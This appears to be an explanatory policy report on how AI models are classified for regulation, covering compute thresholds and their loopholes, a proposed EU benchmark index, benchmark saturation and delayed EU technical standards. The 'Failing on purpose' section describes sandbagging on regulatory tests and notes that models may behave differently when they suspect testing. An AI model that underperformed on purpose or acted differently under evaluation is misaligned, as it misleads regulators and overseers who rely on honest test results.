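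Congress could still override the American state laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though a federal standard is possible.

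### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Evaluations of each model's capabilities would then help decide which safeguards its developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler consider Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, discussed below, too blunt because it does not allow for this limited role.

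A fairly inaccurate filter is acceptable if its mistakes have small consequences. Under SB 53, a small company that trains an unremarkable model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish some information and report any serious incidents. In the EU, the same company would have to assess and reduce systemic risks unless it could persuade the Commission that its model was an exception. Training compute can therefore be a good enough proxy for California's law but too crude for the EU's. Neither law does much about the opposite mistake, missing a dangerous model below the threshold, although the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

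Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Pistillo and Villalobos count about 20 models that appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, so the EU's threshold was then roughly in line with this recommendation. To keep identifying only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise about as fast as the compute used for the largest ones. If that compute grows fourfold each year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

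A legislature that cares about particular dangers might instead need to lower the compute threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and add that regulators might raise it if they learn that models just above it are harmless. Technical evidence cannot settle which way to move the threshold until the legislature decides whether to regulate the most advanced models or the most dangerous ones.

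### How a fixed number drifts

The best-known case against these thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that many techniques improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out the previous year and had more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training compute, by the 6 × N × D formula.

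DeepSeek-V3 is an even more awkward case for the EU, whose presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much less compute is now needed to reach a given level of capability. They trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would match one trained with about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2019. The largest models in the experiment used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth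 of the EU threshold, so the figure for leading models could be quite different.

Heim and Koessler expected this kind of drift to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. Recent data from OpenAI makes that less certain. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

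The chart plots loss against each model's release date, so it does not show how much of the fall in loss came from extra compute. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, its competitors may soon do the same, and a fixed threshold will cover many more models. If OpenAI mostly improved its methods, developers will be able to train equally good models with fewer operations, and the threshold will miss some of them. Either way, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will not rank where it would have in 2023, when the White House chose that number.

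*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and its spare computing capacity at about the same time. In that case the steep rate may not last. But if a legislature reviews its threshold only once a year, several years' worth of drift could still occur between two reviews.

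Loss also leaves out much of what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. California and New York count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so their thresholds reflect some of this progress. But the scaling laws that justify using compute as a proxy describe pretraining, and there is no reason to assume that an operation used in reinforcement learning adds the same amount of capability as one used in pretraining.

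In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Mowshowitz notes that scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback, in Lorica's account, is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A legislature that switched from compute to loss would get a proxy that stays useful for longer, but it would first need an agreed test text and a way to run the test on every company's models.

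### Four loopholes and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer make a more capable model without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. Developers already use these techniques for ordinary engineering reasons, so a regulator cannot assume that a company using one is trying to avoid the law. The evidence covers how much compute the techniques save and does not show that any company has used them for that purpose.

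Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it on general data with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above the 10²⁶ threshold, but Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether the fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already above the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The figure is their estimate of how much extra compute produces a detectable improvement. Loss varies by about 1% between otherwise similar training runs, so they treated a 2% fall as detectable. Under their scaling law, this takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. They add separate rounds of fine-tuning together, so a developer could not avoid the 15% limit by splitting the work. However, a developer could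 fine-tune the same model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an increase of 13%, and bring the total above 10²⁶ without any of the fine-tuning being counted.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid this by counting all later training. The usual objection is that fine-tuning is too common to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The two state laws deal with this by covering only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. But that may leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company adds another 4 × 10²⁵, the model passes the threshold, although on one reading of the laws neither company does.

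**Reusing an existing model.** In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos also cover two related reinforcement learning techniques in which a new model learns from one already trained. The compute savings vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched the others with 60% less compute, while training a small model called MiniMA took one-fiftieth of the compute used for its teacher. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that is below the threshold and nearly as capable.

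One fix is to cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. New York's original law did something similar for the more expensive students, until the amendment removed that provision. The other fix is to assume that distillation reduces the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so that a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations could count as having used 10²⁶. This would be easy to calculate but often wrong, since the reduction in the experiments with distilled models was only a factor of about two and a half.

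California's law already limits how far a company can avoid regulation by keeping a teacher model unreleased and releasing only its student. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it releases the model. If its revenue is high enough, it must publish a risk plan and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks of using such models internally. But the student would probably not count as a frontier model, so the company could release it without the safety information that the law requires for the teacher.

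A developer can train a small model, add parameters to it and continue training, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76% and want regulators to take it into account. The width of that range is a problem because a model expanded with a total of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 6.3 × 10²⁵ if the saving was 20%, and as 2.1 × 10²⁶ if it was 76%. Someone would have to decide which figure applied, and the developer would have good reason to dispute the choice.

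A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute when answering, either by working on a question for longer or by trying it many times and selecting the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute at this stage usually lets a developer use about 100 times less in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that even larger increases in compute at this stage can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

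They recommend that regulators count this compute as well. This would change the proxy more than their other repairs would, because training happens before release, while customers decide after release how long a model works on each question. The same model might spend a second on one customer's question and all night on another's. Either a developer would have to forecast its customers' behaviour to know whether its model was above the threshold, or the law would have to assume the most intensive use anyone could afford.

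Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU, US and British approaches and found that none addresses the computation used when a model is run. Ansari proposes keeping training compute as a preliminary screen and adding separate controls on how companies run their models. Many of the technical tools for such controls already exist, but Ansari judges that none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

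## A proposed benchmark index for the EU's test

The main alternative to counting operations is to test what a model can do. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published a proposal by three outside researchers for doing this under the AI Act. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one index and compares it with a reference model's index. The proposal does not bind the Commission, and the researchers take no position on whether it would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51. But it is specific enough for anyone to apply to real models.

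### From four benchmarks to one number

The worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of math competitions, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models on these benchmarks and estimated a few missing results statistically.

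To combine the four scores into one, they used principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together. The method is easiest to see with two benchmarks, on a chart where each dot is a model, placed by its MMLU-Pro score along the bottom and its GPQA score up the side. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, sloping cloud. Principal component analysis finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. A model's position on that line is a single number that keeps as much as possible of the difference between models. The same calculation works with four benchmarks.

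That line is called the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. This component accounts for 69% of the variance, a measure of how much the models' scores differ. The figure would be about 25% if scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. The next two components account for 18% and 6%.

The benchmarks have a lot in common, but a single number leaves out nearly a third of the differences between models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini both scored 93.9% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but on the mathematics problems Claude scored 56.6% and o1-mini 88.0%. Because the index combines these scores, a model can make up for poor mathematics with good programming.

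Before the calculation, the researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread. The result simplifies to a formula that any provider could use:

Index = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Scores are written as fractions, so 73.2% is 0.732. An index of zero is the average of the 33 models, and a model that answered everything correctly would get 4.90. GPQA has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closer together, so each percentage point adds more to the index. On the common scale, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the weight.

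Because the weights are nearly equal, a plain average of the four scores would work almost as well as the index. Both put the same nine models level with or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which would be much easier to explain to a company or a court.

### Where the line falls

The formula ranks models but does not determine which of them are "the most advanced". A regulator would set that threshold by choosing a reference model on the border of the category and using its index. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which gave a threshold of 0.99, but they describe the choice as arbitrary and for illustration.

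| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

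For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25 = 0.50, or 0.52 with unrounded multipliers. Llama is therefore below the line, although its training compute was nearly four times the amount that triggers the AI Act's presumption. DeepSeek-V3 is well above the line at 1.83, with a third of the triggering amount. If the Commission replaced the compute presumption with this index and this reference model, the presumption would apply to DeepSeek-V3 and no longer to Llama.

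That is a good argument for testing capability directly, but it depends on which reference model is used. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025. Neither is among the 33 models, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, has an index of 2.79. With the threshold set there, the category would shrink from nine models to two, and DeepSeek-V3 would be outside it along with Llama.

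The statistics don't determine which models count as the "most advanced". The researchers recommend setting the threshold between the least capable of those models and the most capable of the rest, so a regulator would need to decide which models belong in the group before setting the threshold that defines it. The researchers leave that decision to the enforcement authority, to make on legal, policy and risk grounds. The same decision could cause trouble in a delegated act.

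### Test conditions and a faulty run

Scores also depend on who runs the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues recorded 43.9% for GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond, while the research group Epoch AI recorded 49%. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists 50% for one version of GPT-4o and 54% for a later one. Epoch AI's figure would raise the line to about 1.16, enough to remove Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from the category. The disagreement is much larger for o1-preview, at 71.7% against Epoch AI's 50%. That difference is worth 0.71 on the index, more than the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

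The proposal therefore specifies the test conditions. The model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples and uses a fixed setting for randomness. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and the other three benchmarks three times each, averaging the results for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that the regulator publish ready-made test software, which would remove many accidental differences between testers.

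DeepSeek-R1's result shows how badly a faulty test run can understate a model's capability. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In this test it repeatedly used up its token allowance before submitting an answer, and its index was −2.66, the third lowest of the 33. In February 2025, the month of the JRC figures, R1 was just five points behind the best American model in a ranking based on people's votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A regulator who relied on the faulty run would have cleared one of the strongest models in the world.

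Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the fault themselves and call the exercise a proof of concept. A regulator could also catch some failures by comparing scores with what guessing would produce. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and R1's 7.1% should have looked suspicious. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, got 1.5% on GPQA and 80.5% on HumanEval.

Errors in the other direction are harder to spot. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. This is almost certainly wrong, though it may be one of the estimated entries. Such rows also affect other models' scores, because the formula's multipliers come from the whole table.

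### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by adding random errors to the scores, removing benchmarks and removing models. Each time, they compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With typical errors of 5 percentage points, tau was 0.91. The 33 models form 528 pairs, of which 23 changed order. Removing one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave a tau between 0.80 and 0.88. Even when the researchers calculated the weights from only three models, the average tau was 0.81.

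The paper calls its analysis preliminary but concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. The overall ranking does look stable. But Kendall's tau treats all pairs of models alike, including pairs in which both models are far from the threshold, and the legal question is only which side of the threshold each model is on.

Small errors can change the result for a model close to the line. Mistral Large scores 0.05 below GPT-4o on the index, and four more correct answers on GPQA would have put it ahead. Typical errors of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark, the smallest that the researchers tried, move the index by about 0.13. With errors of that size, Mistral Large would land above a line fixed at 0.99 about one time in three. The proposal has no margin for borderline results like the one British prosecutors allow for breath tests.

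### Cheap tests first

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in steps, with illustrative cut-offs. A provider first runs MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65% is assumed not to have high-impact capabilities. The provider then tests the remaining models on GPQA-diamond, with a cut-off of 40%, and MATH-level-5, with a cut-off of 45%. Only models that pass these steps are tested on the remaining benchmarks and given an index.

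On the JRC figures, this would work fairly well, since none of the nine models on or above the GPT-4o line would drop out early. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a model has to miss both cut-offs in the second step or just one. Llama 3.1 405B got 35.9% on GPQA and 45.2% on the mathematics problems, so it would miss one cut-off and narrowly pass the other.

DeepSeek-R1 is a more serious problem. Its faulty run scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so testing would have stopped there. That score is low but plausible for a test with ten options per question, and nobody would have seen the 7.1% on GPQA that revealed the fault.

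The last step would add two benchmarks that the formula leaves out. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software problems, and MLE-bench tests them on machine-learning engineering. In both, models work as agents, carrying out many steps with tools such as a code editor. To limit the cost, Hobbhahn and colleagues would use reduced versions, with 50 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. Adding the two benchmarks would require running them on the whole set of models and recalculating the weights, so the published formula is only a demonstration.

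### What saturation does to the index

The best models now get nearly everything right on most of these benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses as an example of rapid saturation. GPT-5 scored 98% on MATH-level-5 in 2025, and by early 2026 the best result on MMLU-Pro was about 90%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, compared with 65% for experts with PhDs.

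A model that matched all these results would have an index of about 4.45. The maximum is 4.90, which would leave 0.45 for all further progress, slightly less than the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Saturation removes the differences between the best models, where the AI Act needs the line, though it hardly affects the index's ability to separate weak models from good ones.

On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed 26 results of at least 90% on GPQA-diamond, all within about ten questions of one another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored one point higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which cost about 13 times as much to use. The cheaper model is unlikely to have been the more advanced of the two, although price is a poor measure of capability.

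Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed retiring a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. This rule is too weak because it would keep GPQA-diamond in use, since the top three models on Vals AI's list scored between 94.7% and 95.5%. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA-diamond on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

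Some benchmark questions have wrong or disputed answers, so even a perfect model could not reach 100%. The proposal lets the regulator lower the maximum to allow for this, but someone would first have to find the bad questions. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, more usefully defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score near the highest achievable level and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from measurement error. By its index, 29 of 60 benchmarks that developers commonly report show high or very high saturation.

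A high score can also mean that a model has seen the questions before, because public benchmarks circulate online and can end up in training data. Stanford HAI lists this contamination among the reasons for doubting published scores, along with unusual test set-ups and cases where independent testers got lower results than the developer. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public so that providers can test their own models, but suggest that the regulator could also keep some questions hidden.

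### A new line every six months

Under the proposal, the regulator would respond to rapid progress by replacing saturated benchmarks, moving the threshold and revising the test instructions twice a year, perhaps with the help of an expert group. GPT-4o shows why the threshold would have to move. It was the illustrative threshold in February 2025, and by September 2026, 118 of the 138 entries on Vals AI's GPQA list had scored higher than its best result.

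Replacement benchmarks may be hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Stanford HAI reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, which is in the proposed set, rose from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

New tests also cost more than old ones. GPQA cost about $100,000 to create, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post. The post estimates that paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per task, could easily cost over a million dollars. Models may saturate such a benchmark before its creators finish it.

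The proposal's selection criteria favour benchmarks that are public, cost less than about $1,000 to run and have, for instance, more than 100 citations. Epoch AI expects useful new benchmarks to involve images, longer tasks, answers that are hard to grade or problems that human experts cannot solve. Many of these would be too expensive or too new to qualify, and a benchmark could well be saturated by the time it has 100 citations.

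The legal timetable is another obstacle. If each update needed a delegated act, the objection period could last six months, and an update might take effect just as the next was due. The Commission might avoid this by putting only the general method in the delegated act and the changing details elsewhere, but a company could object that those details determine whether the duties apply to it.

As the threshold rises, some models would leave the category. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this, and it follows from the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. Models could leave quickly. On Epoch AI's separate capabilities index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3, released four months apart, was 4.4 points. A provider's duties could end even though its model had not changed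 and people were still using it. The Act would also need a way to release models that entered the category through the compute presumption.

### Failing on purpose

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to make its model score poorly on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. It could train the model to give wrong answers, or run the tests in a way that limits the model's performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, its figure would replace the provider's.

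They also expect reputation to deter companies from submitting low scores, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers. The deterrent would be weaker if a company could submit a low score under the official conditions and advertise a higher one from its own set-up. The regulator could at least compare the two and ask for an explanation.

The step-by-step procedure makes sandbagging easier. A developer would have to lower DeepSeek-V3's GPQA score from 55% to under 30%, not far above guessing, to get the model below the GPT-4o line through that score alone. But if the developer lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 76% to just under 65%, testing would stop after the first step. A regulator could prevent this by sometimes running the full set of benchmarks on models that fail early.

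Current models often suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

### Three other ways to measure

The JRC's companion studies take different approaches to classification. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject averaging benchmark scores, since 70% on a hard test shows more ability than 70% on an easy one. They rate how much each question demands of particular abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding text. A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To measure each ability separately, they leave out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured.

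Testers can replace easy questions with harder ones and keep the same scale, so saturation is less of a problem. Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 can solve a level 3 problem and one in 100,000 can solve a level 5 problem. Testing that many people is impractical, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting specialists for the hard ones.

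Their study is about whether a model is general-purpose, which comes before the question of whether it poses systemic risk, and it also has trouble classifying models near the threshold. They suggest that a threshold of about 4.0 fits what people would expect of a general-purpose model. On a simple average of the abilities, GPT-4o scores 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.73, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 4.13. The threshold would therefore count the small model as general-purpose but exclude GPT-4o, a result few people would agree with.

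Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes considering both general capability and the results of safety benchmarks that test for specific dangers, because a model can be mediocre overall and still give useful help with a cyberattack. To save money, only models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses would take the more demanding safety tests. But that could miss a dangerous model of modest general ability, which is the kind of case that motivates the proposal. The available tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, but those for manipulation are at an early stage.

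The third approach is to count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, whether through an app or through another company's software. Some harms depend more on reach than on ability. A slight bias in a model that screens job applications matters much more if millions of people use the model. Providers of online services can count their users reasonably well, but people who download a model and run it on their own computers are much harder to count. Reach is also known only after release, so it cannot replace a test that providers apply beforehand.

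### Which risks the benchmarks cover

The EU's code of practice for these models names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover these risks in *Bench-2-CoP*. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model label which of the code's capabilities and tendencies each one tests. The labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

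On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions test a model's tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and 31.2% test its reliability. A question can fall into more than one category. Only 31 questions test the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 test knowledge related to weapons, and five test autonomy. None tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

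Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels by risk. Manipulation is relevant to 88.2% of the questions, weapons to 1.7%, cyberattacks to 0.8% and loss of control to 0.4%. The manipulation figure greatly overstates coverage, because it includes every question about hallucination and social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Even the 1.7% for weapons is probably too high. More than half of it comes from a label for the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which the language model gave to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. That benchmark tests expert knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and the humanities, so three-quarters of its questions seem unlikely to reveal harmful tendencies.

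The study does not cover any of the four benchmarks in the JRC formula. Its largest source is MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and it leaves out coding and mathematics tests on the grounds that they have little to do with safety. If Prandi and colleagues are right about that, the formula's benchmarks would measure these risks no better. But the AI Act's definition depends on which models are the most advanced, and a general index can identify those without measuring any particular danger. The index would be a poor guide to what a provider should do once its model is in the category.

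The study leaves out most specialised safety benchmarks, so it also does not show that tests for these risks are missing altogether. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks chosen for the four risks, an average of about 300 per risk, and runs them on every model under the same conditions.

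## Late technical standards for the EU's high-risk AI systems

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk AI systems", which are finished products and services, not the general-purpose models behind some of them. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI that is a safety component in a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk. A company can usually tell from these lists whether the rules cover its system, but it is much harder to tell whether the system complies.

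### The law first, the details later

The EU has regulated many products in two stages since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach. The legislation contains only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards supply the technical details, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. For instance, the law on toys requires that they not catch fire too easily. A standard then specifies what flame to hold against a toy, for how long, and how fast the fire may spread.

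The standards bodies' committees must agree on each standard by consensus. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and its own request before citing it in the Official Journal. Citation triggers the presumption of conformity. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

This works well when the standards are ready before the law applies. Legislators don't need to know how to test flammability, and a committee can improve the test without an amendment to the law. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so the essential requirements apply with or without them. If a standard is late, a company must work out for itself how to prove that it meets the requirement.

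### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 is the last of the seven articles that the European Commission's request to the standards bodies treats as essential requirements. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions for use to state how accurate they are and by what metrics. It doesn't specify a metric or a level. It also calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so legislators knew that the measuring instruments were missing.

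Suppose a company sells software that shortlists job applicants, and tests two versions on 1,000 applications, of which 100 are from suitable people. Version A shortlists 90 of the suitable people and 60 unsuitable ones. Counting the 10 suitable people it rejects, it makes 70 mistakes, so 93% of its decisions are correct. Version B shortlists 50 people, all of them suitable, so 95% of its decisions are correct. Version B is more accurate by this measure, but it rejects half of the suitable applicants, and software that rejected everybody would score 90%.

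The company therefore has to choose a metric before it can judge whether the software's score is high enough. It also needs a way to decide which applicants were suitable. If it uses hiring managers' past decisions, a score of 95% means only that the software usually agrees with the managers, who may have been wrong or biased.

Similar questions arise for robustness, which is roughly how well a system keeps working when its inputs contain errors or differ from what it normally sees. The company could add spelling mistakes to the applications or change their layout, then run the test again. If version A's score fell from 93% to 88%, the company could not determine from Article 15 whether that drop was acceptable or whether it had tried the right changes.

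A harmonised standard could settle much of this by specifying how to choose a metric, assemble the test data and report the results. It is less likely to set a pass mark, because Article 15 covers both hiring software and medical devices, and a tolerable error rate for one may be far too high for the other. Even with a finished standard, the company might have to justify its own figure, but it would know what a good justification must include.

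Missing standards also limit who can assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Article 43 allows a provider to assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards. If no such standards exist and the Commission has not issued its own technical rules, an independent body must do the assessment. EU countries have also been late in setting up the arrangements for these bodies.

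### Three years and five months to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked them to deliver the standards by April 2025. That would have given companies 16 months to apply them before the first high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026.

The standards bodies missed the deadline. In April 2025 they announced that the standards would be ready in 2026, according to Euronews (2025), and a Commission spokesperson suggested that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" in the meantime. In June the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025. The bodies were unlikely to meet this deadline given their April announcement, and they missed it too.

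CEN and CENELEC explained the delay in slides published by the Council of the European Union. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, people with different interests took time to agree, and many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard. The two organizations projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, around or after the date when companies were supposed to start complying.

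These explanations are plausible, but the complexity was foreseeable. Legislators wrote "appropriate" because they could not say how accurate every kind of system should be, and the committee then faced the same problem. The committee also had to start from a draft of the law. The Act became final in July 2024, and the Commission took almost another year to issue a request based on the final text.

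If the standards bodies don't deliver on time, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. But the specifications were late too, according to recital 40 of the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up their work, in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS explains that the package cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller drafting group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the leaders of several of the standards projects asked for the usual process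 back and objected to leaving the final drafting to handpicked experts.

Their objection matters because a private committee would be making decisions that go beyond engineering. A standard for Article 15, for example, could influence how often hiring software may wrongly reject someone. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing their affiliations. Seven Commission officials observed the committee's work but had no vote.

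The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

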